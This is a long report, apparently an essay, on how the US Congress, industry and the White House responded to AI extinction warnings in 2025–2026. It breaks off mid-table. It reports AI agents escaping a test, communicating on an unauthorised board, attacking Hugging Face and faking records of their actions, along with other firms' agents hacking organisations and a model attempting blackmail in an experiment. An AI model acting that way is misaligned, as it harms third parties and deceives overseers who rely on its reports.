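Congress returned to the subject of superintelligence in June 2025, at a hearing about China. The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party heard from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Thomas Mahnken, a defence scholar. In the hearing's title, the committee said that American AI must lead, and members spent much of the session on chip smuggling and Chinese models. But Beall told them that besides the familiar race between countries there was a second one, humanity's race against time to avoid losing control of superintelligence.

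Members of both parties asked about the second race. The committee's top Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a film clip and warned of a rogue AI army. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes him as saying that no country should release such AI "until we know it's safe". Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told Beall his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats facing the country. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of a system, and whether a mistake by any government could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

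Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude attempted blackmail. Clark replied that safety testing could help catch such behaviour. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that would do their own research and development. Beall told him this was the line the United States must not let China cross. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that what members had heard had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

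Some of the most direct questions got no proper answer because members have about five minutes each. Tokuda had used most of hers on other subjects before she reached superintelligence. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions and asked Beall what it should cover. Beall started with missiles and autonomous weapons and ran out of time as he got to superintelligence.

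Many members were still thinking mainly about winning the AI race. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic handled conflicts of interest, given its staff's links to Open Philanthropy and the Biden administration.

Transformer wrote that this wave of interest felt more durable than the one in spring 2023, but conceded that this might be wishful thinking. One good reason for doubt was that Dunn, Moran and Dusty Johnson had all voted a month earlier for the budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws. It was an enormous bill about taxes and spending, so their votes reveal little about their views on AI, but they do show that AI was a low priority for them. In the Senate, Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Rand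 Paul, all Republicans, reportedly asked their leader that same week to remove the provision.

### Spring 2026

Bernie Sanders later became prominent for talking about extinction, but in December 2025 he was still mainly worried about jobs. In a CNN interview that month, he complained that Congress had not seriously discussed AI and asked of the billionaires developing it, "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" (Bowden, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*).

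On 29 April 2026 Sanders chaired a panel at the Capitol on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, attended in person, and two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined online. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reported that Sanders cited the 2023 extinction statement and said the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. All four guests agreed that Geoffrey Hinton was not exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Sanders had chosen the guests, so their agreement is weak evidence of what experts think and better evidence of what he now wanted senators to hear.

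A House Oversight subcommittee had held a less orderly discussion on 16 April. Members were supposed to talk about AI and American power, and many of them brought up whatever worried them most. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes the result:

| Member | What the member raised |
|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw, Virginia Democrat | Federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots |
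| William Timmons, South Carolina Republican | Pornographic images of real people |
| John McGuire, Virginia Republican | An AI refusing on moral grounds to let American forces kill |
| Yassamin Ansari, Arizona Democrat | The use of AI in the war with Iran, energy and the climate |
| Dave Min, California Democrat | A popular revolt if Congress ignored AI's effects |
| Eli Crane, Arizona Republican | Whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction" |

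Crane, a conservative former Navy SEAL and an unlikely ally of Sanders, asked the only question on this list that clearly concerned human survival. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, but that the government should pay for much more safety research. Beall, who had been more direct about superintelligence in 2025, warned them that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not deal with AI's national security problems.

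Some members remained enthusiastic. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared an AI-run factory to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

Ansari moved furthest in the months that followed. By September she was backing the House bill to ban superintelligence.

### Ten days in September

That summer OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. METR and the safety group Redwood Research published an independent review of the episode on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The reviewers found that agents had faked records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts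 examined, though only on a small scale. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also hacked other organisations.

Members of Congress were uneasy before anyone resigned. In August, House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call AI executives to testify. In early September, Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, met their party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to propose a select committee on AI. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September.

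Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic on 8 September after four months and gave up his shares. In a post on X he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years. Their agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

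Members responded the next day with several proposals. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described federal lawmakers as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a regulator like those for aviation and nuclear power. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted urgent talks with China about guardrails and testing. Moran, who had asked about self-improving AI at the China hearing, urged prudence and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Hawley told Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Blumenthal also wrote to Altman about it.

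Sanders also wrote to his fellow senators that day, inviting them to an hour-long private briefing a week later. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the speakers were due to be Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton could explain why he feared extinction, and Cotra could describe what a group of agents had already done.

By 11 September Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was collecting signatures for a letter asking Speaker Johnson to recall the House immediately and keep it in session until it advanced bipartisan safeguards. George Whitesides, Lori Trahan and Lieu were the first to sign. They imagined children reading a "post-apocalyptic history", probably written by AI, of why Congress slept (quoted in Solender, 2026, in *Scoop*). But the dangers they named were large cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop biological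 or chemical weapons, according to NBC Palm Springs' *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay asking for a global slowdown in AI development. Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. Members of Congress who had worried about harming the industry could now point out that its leaders were asking for restraint. "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated," Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, had already told Axios. His claim was too strong, because the companies still disagreed about a bill under discussion in the Senate, whose strongest supporter was OpenAI. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups suspected the bill would let companies police themselves.

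### Johnson says no

In a March speech, Speaker Johnson had promised to "regulate only where we must" (Speaker of the House, 2026). The warnings did little to change his position. On 13 September he told CNN that an emergency session would hand China the lead. According to NPR, he said that he supported guardrails but that companies, not Congress, had to take responsibility for policing safety. He wanted members to meet the leading AI executives instead. The AI legislation he scheduled for that week was about data centres and electricity bills.

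Luna's request put her at odds with her own Speaker, and few other Republicans joined her. But by 16 September, 107 Democrats, about half of the party's members in the House, had signed Liccardo's letter. Johnson signalled the same day that the recess would go ahead.

A milder letter won more Republican support. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, sent it to both Johnson and Jeffries with nine colleagues' signatures, including those of the Republicans Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. They asked for action "as soon as practicable" rather than a cancelled recess, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They also complained that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

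The two letters had much the same purpose, and Trahan and Lieu signed both. But in his letter to the Speaker, Liccardo wrote that Americans could be forgiven for thinking Congress unserious, and he publicly accused the Speaker of shutting it down for seven weeks. A Republican who signed would have joined an attack on the party's own leader two months before an election. Liccardo therefore probably lost Republican signatures for reasons that had little to do with AI.

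Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators. PauseAI's volunteers had been taught to ask for one too, but Schumer wanted his to cover the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, The Straits Times reported.

On 17 September Katherine Clark, the second-ranking House Democrat, said that AI safety was neither a Republican nor a Democratic issue (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). She spoke at an event where only Democratic leaders appeared. Johnson had cancelled that day's votes, so the House left a day early to campaign and was not due back until 9 November.

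### What Sanders told the Senate in December

After the Democrats won in November, the debate shifted to what they would do in January. The debate had not led to a law by 2 December, when Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech.

Sanders told senators he saw "a real possibility" that people would lose control of AI and that humanity might not survive, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). But he also told them to listen to experts rather than to him, because he wasn't one. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he cited Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, Bengio's fear that machines might turn against us, and Musk's doubt that humans would still be in control in ten years. Quoting Musk was particularly useful because he runs one of the companies Sanders wants to restrain.

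Sanders could also cite Amodei's latest decision. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, but IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* described only a delay in training the next one while the company improved its safety measures.

Sanders asked his colleagues to trust the evidence, but one figure in his speech was less solid. He said that 46 of the 47 communities that voted on data centres had chosen to stop or limit them. A separate count of that November's ballot measures found that about 33 restrictive ones passed, out of roughly 45. The two counts may cover different votes.

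Sanders allowed that AI might go well without new laws, but said he would rather be safe than sorry. This seems the right argument for a politician to make about extinction. He and most other senators can't judge for themselves whether Hinton's estimate is sound, but they can decide whether a 10% chance is too high.

### What members meant

Members and groups differ a great deal in how much they concede in these statements. The table shows the closest each came to warning of extinction.

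| Who | When | What they said or asked for | What they meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokuda (Democrat) | June 2025 | Superintelligence is among the largest existential threats | Extinction or loss of control, based on Beall's testimony |
| Crane (Republican) | April 2026 | Are we "engineering our own destruction"? | A question, though a worried one |
| Luna (Republican) | September 2026 | A special session on AI and the country's future | Unclear |
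| Cruz (Republican) | September 2026 | Musk once put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10–20% | Extinction, in someone else's words |
| Liccardo and 106 other Democrats | September 2026 | "Catastrophic risk" from advanced AI | Mainly cyberattacks and weapons |
| Beyer, Obernolte and eight others | September 2026 | Act before "true catastrophes occur" | Escaped agents, and damage to infrastructure and finance |
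| Schumer (Democrat) | September 2026 | A classified briefing | Testing, China and cyberattacks |
| Sanders (Independent) | December 2026 | A real possibility that AI ends humanity's existence | Extinction, in his own voice and citing experts |

Most of the activity in September was therefore about risks smaller than extinction, even though a warning about extinction had prompted it. The clearest example is Liccardo's letter, which more than a hundred members signed. It referred jokingly to the apocalypse, but members who signed it had to accept only that AI makes cyberattacks and weapons more dangerous, which few people in Congress would dispute.

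Warning about cyberattacks is politically safer for members of Congress than warning about extinction, because they can cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A member who says AI will kill everyone has to explain how, and may look foolish if it doesn't happen soon. Warnings about escaped agents fall somewhere between the two. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, but it was a small, real example of AI doing something its makers hadn't wanted and didn't notice. Members who worry about such escapes already accept part of the argument for extinction risk, perhaps without realising it.

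### Who changed their minds

Ted Lieu was alarmed in 2023. In 2024 he doubted what a law should do and asked which harm Congress was trying to stop, but he never said that the danger was imaginary. By 2026 he was sponsoring a bill with Moran to make developers keep a way of shutting their systems down. Agents that escape a test and hack another company are a good answer to his 2024 question, and a way to shut them down is a natural remedy.

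**Jay Obernolte** once mocked "evil robots" but later joined Trahan in proposing the FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risks. He has clearly become more willing to regulate frontier models through a national framework, but he may still find talk of extinction silly. He had already said in 2024 that AI could have very serious consequences, and the letter he signed in September 2026 is about agents that had escaped, not about robots taking over the world.

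Cruz is harder to read. He heard Musk's estimate on his own podcast in early 2025 and was shocked by it, he recalled in remarks reported by Mediafax's *Majoritatea americanilor ce suspendarea dezvoltării IA*, which cites the Guardian. That September he nonetheless proposed a "light-touch" framework and a bill to let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, as described in Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*. The exemptions could have lasted up to ten years. (In fairness, they would have mattered more for AI in medicine and finance than for frontier models, since few federal rules applied to those.)

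A year later Cruz was discussing a bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar. He also shared social media posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated his resignation with non-profits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Cruz apparently finds the danger frightening but distrusts some of the people warning about it. His case fits poorly with the theory that members will act once somebody explains the risk to them, because he heard a figure of 10–20% from Musk, whom he had good reason to take seriously, and still spent that year on deregulation.

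Hawley's and Blumenthal's positions changed less in 2026 than the headlines suggest. They had proposed licences for powerful AI in 2023 and introduced their bill to test advanced systems in September 2025. Blumenthal's views changed most in the summer of 2023, while Hawley has been suspicious of AI companies throughout.

Sanders mostly changed his emphasis. He objected to billionaires controlling AI before he talked much about extinction, and he still objects to it. The danger to human survival gave him a far stronger reason to object, and led him to move from calling for a halt to data centres to calling for a ban on superintelligence. Casar, a former labour organiser who leads House progressives, reached the same position.

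### Different reasons for similar fears

Democrats usually start their case with the conduct of AI companies. Sanders says that executives chase profit and that the public has had almost no say in what they build. At a press conference on 16 September, Trahan, Beyer, Lieu and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made a less sweeping version of this argument, each saying that voluntary self-audits were not enough. For someone with this view, extinction is the worst harm an unaccountable company might cause, and a regulator is the obvious remedy.

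Republicans who distrust the industry more often talk about children, faith and ordinary people's dignity. When Blackburn helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, she said it would let technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives. Hawley told a conservative conference that September that transhumanism, the wish to use technology to go beyond human limits, was incompatible with American ideals that he traced to Christianity. Like Sanders, he also cares about jobs, and with Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, he proposed requiring companies to report the jobs they cut because of AI.

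These reasons overlap enough for members to work together on some issues. Hawley and Blumenthal, for example, have proposed testing advanced models and banning AI companions for minors. But the reasons support different policies. A parent's complaint about a chatbot is a reason for age limits and lawsuits. Someone who thinks AI offends human dignity might object to superintelligence even if engineers could prove it safe, which is a stronger objection than most AI safety researchers would make.

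Members within each party disagree about China. Johnson cites it as a reason to avoid emergency regulation, while Tokuda asked at the China hearing what would happen if Beijing lost control of its own AI. Moulton wanted an agreement with America's adversaries, and Van Hollen wanted talks. Beall's description of two races is useful to advocates because a member can use it to stay tough on China and still ask about superintelligence, but the member may remember only the first race. Torres's view that the winner would become the century's superpower is a good argument for building superintelligence quickly if one believes anyone could control it.

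Party also affects how members talk about delay. After Coxon resigned, many Democrats promised to act in 2027 if they won, and Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. These statements were good campaign material, but they gave Republicans a reason to see the warnings as electioneering. They also left out that Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and 2024 and held forums there without passing a law on frontier AI. Sanders was more even-handed when he said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties.

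### The members who disagree

Few members have disputed the extinction claim on the record since September 2026. Johnson told colleagues not to panic, but he seems to object more to passing emergency legislation because of the warnings than to the warnings themselves.

The bluntest rejection came from an unnamed Democrat, the party's most senior member on a committee. "I think he's wrong," the member said of Coxon, adding that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, Solender reported. The member wanted a select committee on AI so that the member's own staff would not have to waste time learning about the subject.

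ControlAI reports almost the opposite from its briefings, where it says lawmakers respect advocates who speak plainly about extinction. Both accounts can be true, because lawmakers who dislike the message are likely to be polite in the meeting and save their opinion for a journalist who won't name them. The anonymous member is only one lawmaker, but advocates should want to know how many others feel the same way, since senior Democrats on House committees will often become chairs when the party takes over in January.

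Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of what members of Congress have said about extinction. Solender wrote that within three days of Coxon's resignation, dozens of members had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. But that figure counts members who wanted something done about AI, including Moran, who called for caution, and Sanders, who called for a ban.

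An independent count could include any lawmaker who explicitly mentioned extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, the rule ControlAI uses for its British declarations, whether or not the group had briefed them. Sanders, Casar, Ansari and Tokuda would qualify. Signing Liccardo's letter would probably not be enough, which would exclude most of the 107. Cruz would qualify because he repeated Musk's odds, even though he doubted Coxon's motives and had opposed strict rules for AI companies. A useful count would therefore have to record separately whether members said they believed the warning and what they wanted Congress to do about it.

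## Opposition from industry, the White House and other critics

Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte voiced doubts about frontier AI rules in 2024, while a well-funded campaign was urging Congress to worry less about AI's dangers. Politico reported that year that IBM and Meta were leading the campaign, along with Nvidia, smaller AI start-ups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They coordinated only loosely, but they all argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a danger to human existence, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

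The companies had interests at stake. Meta and IBM published model weights, and a licensing system is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in start-ups that would have to pay for compliance.

Politico concluded that the campaign had already led important lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Obernolte fits that account better than Lieu does, because he had been talking to IBM and its allies. Lieu had asked about a law's purpose, as any careful legislator might have. The campaigners had an easier job than the safety groups, since they mostly wanted Congress to do nothing.

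### What companies spend on lobbying

Meta spent $24.2 million on federal lobbying in 2024, more than any other technology company, followed by Amazon and Google, according to Axios (2025). Microsoft spent $10.4 million, according to Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. OpenAI did not hire its first federal lobbyists until November 2023, and Issue One put its 2024 spending at $1.8 million.

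OpenAI passed that total in the first half of 2026. It spent $1 million in the first quarter, while Anthropic spent $1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, OpenAI spent $1.2 million and Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Quartz (2026) reported. By then, Anthropic was spending more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

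In the second quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly five times as much on lobbying as the CAIS Action Fund reportedly spent in all of 2025. But Anthropic lobbies partly for safety rules, so not all of its spending counts as opposition. The totals also cover every subject a company lobbies on, which in 2024 included privacy, patents and children's safety online.

Counts of lobbyists have the same problem. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet had 88 and Meta 86. Public Citizen counted only people who lobbied on AI in 2025, and found 91 working for the US Chamber of Commerce, 63 for Microsoft, 55 for Meta and 48 for Amazon. The 30 organizations with the most AI lobbyists were all corporations or their trade groups.

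Some of those corporations want stricter rules for reasons other than extinction. Record labels, for example, worry about copyright and imitation. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as some large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government.

ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that companies describe their lobbying as education. ControlAI describes its briefings the same way. A congressional aide with half an hour a year for AI may therefore hear two incompatible accounts of it, and the companies can afford to repeat theirs far more often.

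Access may matter more than numbers. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that when White House officials and senior Republican aides consider a move that could affect AI companies, they regularly call Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, before anyone else outside government. By contrast, ControlAI has to write repeatedly to get a first meeting.

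### Two networks of super PACs

Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, launched the first big AI super PAC in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a committee that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish its opponents and reward allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Public First, which wants stricter rules, followed within months. Brad Carson of ARI co-founded it.

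Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The group has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, and a non-profit arm that can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First supplied its own spending figure.

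| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The safety-minded network appears to have spent more than the industry network, although its opponents also gave heavily through other channels. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

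Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge reported that Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition has limited effect, since a gift that pays for a group's other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on candidates. In February, Sludge (2026) put Anthropic's planned political spending at $20 million.

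Meta committed $65 million to electing state officials who favour AI, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. This spending affects Congress only indirectly. If those officials block strict AI laws in their states, Meta has less need for Congress to override state law.

### The races

The two networks spent more on the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan than on any other contest. Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law, lost that primary even though Public First, on the safety side, spent $15 million supporting him, almost twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent opposing him. Sledge, working from election filings, put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

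The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again. Both networks then spent far less. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

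White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI committees had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with results the morning after the election. But over $64 million of the $74.7 million they spent on losing sides was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won. White's totals also combine committees that want opposite AI policies, so they are a poor measure of how the AI industry did.

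The examples below draw on White, NDTV Profit, Miller and colleagues, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied committee for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| California House seat | $3 million from Public First to a committee for Scott Wiener, a Democrat | Wiener won |
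| North Carolina House primary | Over $1.6 million from Public First for Valerie Foushee, a Democrat | Foushee won |
| Alabama House seat | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado House seat | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Florida House seat | Over $300,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, in the primaries | Moskowitz won |

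Wiener and Rutinel are the most useful gains for the safety groups because both have experience writing major AI bills in state legislatures. They don't necessarily support a ban on superintelligence, and Foushee promised the narrower steps of regulating chatbots and demanding transparency and technical standards.

The national swing to the Democrats, who won both chambers, explains much of the rest. The Republicans backed by Public First did badly and the Democrats it backed did well. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres also helped Democrats in important races. Sludge had found in February that most of Leading the Future's advertisements didn't mention AI, so the voters who saw those advertisements weren't being asked to choose an AI policy.

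Neither network can rely on the people it helped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship after supporting state AI regulation. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

Leading the Future can succeed despite some disappointments because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. He was advising the other side to build a broad coalition, but the same rule means his donors need only 41 senators to block a bill.

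### Companies that ask for rules

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, published the request, and the company emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now", IAPP reported. When Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown a few days later, he also supported giving outside evaluators access to the companies' models, according to Dossier, a conservative newsletter hostile to both men.

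The table compares OpenAI's position with the advocates' demands. The first four demands come from the groups that seek regulation, including ARI and Encode, and the last two come from PauseAI US and ControlAI.

| Advocates' demand | OpenAI's position in September |
|---|---|
| Binding federal safety rules | In favour |
| Government, not companies, sets the standards | Also wants "industry-led standards" |
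| The law requires independent audits | Altman backed access for outside evaluators |
| States may go further than Congress | Supports state laws that strengthen "the broader AI safety ecosystem" |
| A pause on the most powerful AI | Would accept slower progress as a cost of global standards |
| A ban on superintelligence | Did not ask for one |

OpenAI's stated position had moved much closer to that of the groups that seek regulation, but who writes the rules remains unresolved. An industry standard that Congress later makes compulsory could satisfy Lehane's request while leaving the companies to decide what counts as safe. Anthropic and the safety groups suspected that the Senate bill OpenAI favoured would do this. Brockman, the company's president, had also been a leading donor over the previous year to a super PAC that wanted as little regulation as possible. His donations were personal,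 but a senator could reasonably ask whether he or Lehane spoke for OpenAI.

Amodei went further by asking for a slowdown, with outside monitors and eventually coordination with China. That overlaps more with PauseAI's demands than with ControlAI's, because a company can slow down and still intend to build superintelligence later, with better safeguards.

Other companies opposed the effort. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the fears "made up". Dossier reported that Nvidia, Palantir, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Salesforce had in recent months warned Congress against blanket restrictions on frontier models with published weights. This is roughly the 2024 coalition with some new members. The involvement of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic made the warnings harder for the coalition to dismiss as the work of outsiders, but easier to portray as a scheme by two rivals.

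### The White House

Trump dismissed the extinction warnings in September and described the American lead over China as "a pretty good period". By then, his administration had set up a voluntary system under which AI companies can submit new models for a 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz describe it as full of loopholes, and it leaves out open-source models. Concern for reputation may lead some companies to take part, but reckless ones can ignore it.

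Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and suggested that the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them from competitors, Dossier reported. His objection is narrower than Trump's, since someone can share Vance's suspicion and still think AI is dangerous. Speaker Johnson's position is between Trump's and Vance's. He wanted guardrails but left companies to enforce them.

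David Sacks, who used to run AI policy for Trump, called Coxon's warning a coordinated media operation meant to frighten people into accepting onerous rules. Coxon says the decision was his alone, and the anger of many other researchers that month would have been hard to stage.

Some officials wanted to do more about safety but were afraid of getting ahead of the president. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives call Trump when they hear of a policy they dislike, and that the policy is then changed or dropped. ControlAI's plan assumes that pressure from Congress, voters and the press will eventually reach the president. If Garcia is right, executives can reach Trump sooner and undo months of briefings with one call.

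### Inquiries into foreign influence

In mid-September, Trump also began a series of posts describing opposition to AI as a conspiracy that leads back to China, according to Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*. Two days after the first posts, the Justice Department reminded the public that anyone acting in the United States at a foreign government's direction must register with the department or notify it. People who don't can face up to five years in prison.

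The department named no group or protest. It promised in the same statement not to inhibit free speech, according to The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. The law covers only people under foreign direction or control, so agreeing with the Chinese government isn't an offence. The timing might still unsettle a volunteer planning a first visit to Congress.

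Republican lawmakers asked for several inquiries in 2026, all concerned mainly with opposition to data centres:

- On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign efforts to turn Americans against AI infrastructure (Cotton, 2026).
- The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, and two colleagues put similar questions to the FBI and the president's science advisers, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*.
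- On 21 July six House Republicans wrote to the Justice Department about foreign-linked advocacy on AI (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026).
- In September the House Republicans Jason Smith and John Moolenaar urged the tax authorities to look into non-profits, according to Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*.

The July letter names a network of left-wing groups linked to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China, but no AI safety group. Nathaniel Moran, who signed the letter, is also a sponsor of the kill switch bill, so he evidently worries about both Chinese influence on the AI debate and AI itself.

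Much of the evidence in these requests comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin. It alleges that Chinese and Russian state media, American non-profits and foreign billionaires all contributed to the opposition to data centres, and that some of the money reached the coalition behind the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium. It would be strange to accuse ControlAI of this, because it opposes such moratoriums.

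One earlier request did name an AI safety organisation. In late 2024 Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. He cited its staff's lobbying in Washington, its comments on federal policy, and a conference it was holding in San Francisco with a British government institute, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). The link to a foreign government was his best evidence. Lobbying and commenting on policy are ordinary work for a policy institute, though the law can require registration for such work if a foreign body directs it.

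Cruz's letter is the only one about an AI safety group in ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*, a list of such requests since 2018. None of the listed requests names ControlAI, PauseAI or FLI, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the July letter.

ControlAI's British origins could still attract scrutiny under the foreign agents law, which covers private foreign organisations as well as governments, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Reminds Public Of Penalties For Unregistered Foreign Agents*. But people who work for a private foreign organisation can generally avoid registering as foreign agents by registering as lobbyists instead, as ControlAI's American arm did in July 2025.

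### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The administration's case rests mostly on this objection. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and other officials argue that a military doesn't win by slowing its own technology and hoping its adversary will do the same. Sanger and Volz call the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

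Whether it really is one depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Suppose the United States values winning the race at +10, losing it at −10, a tie or a joint halt at 0, and extinction at −100. Suppose also that the risk of extinction is the same whether one country builds superintelligence or both do. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the source of the disagreement.

| Risk of extinction if anyone builds it | China's choice | Value to the US of stopping | Value to the US of building |
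|---|---|---|---|
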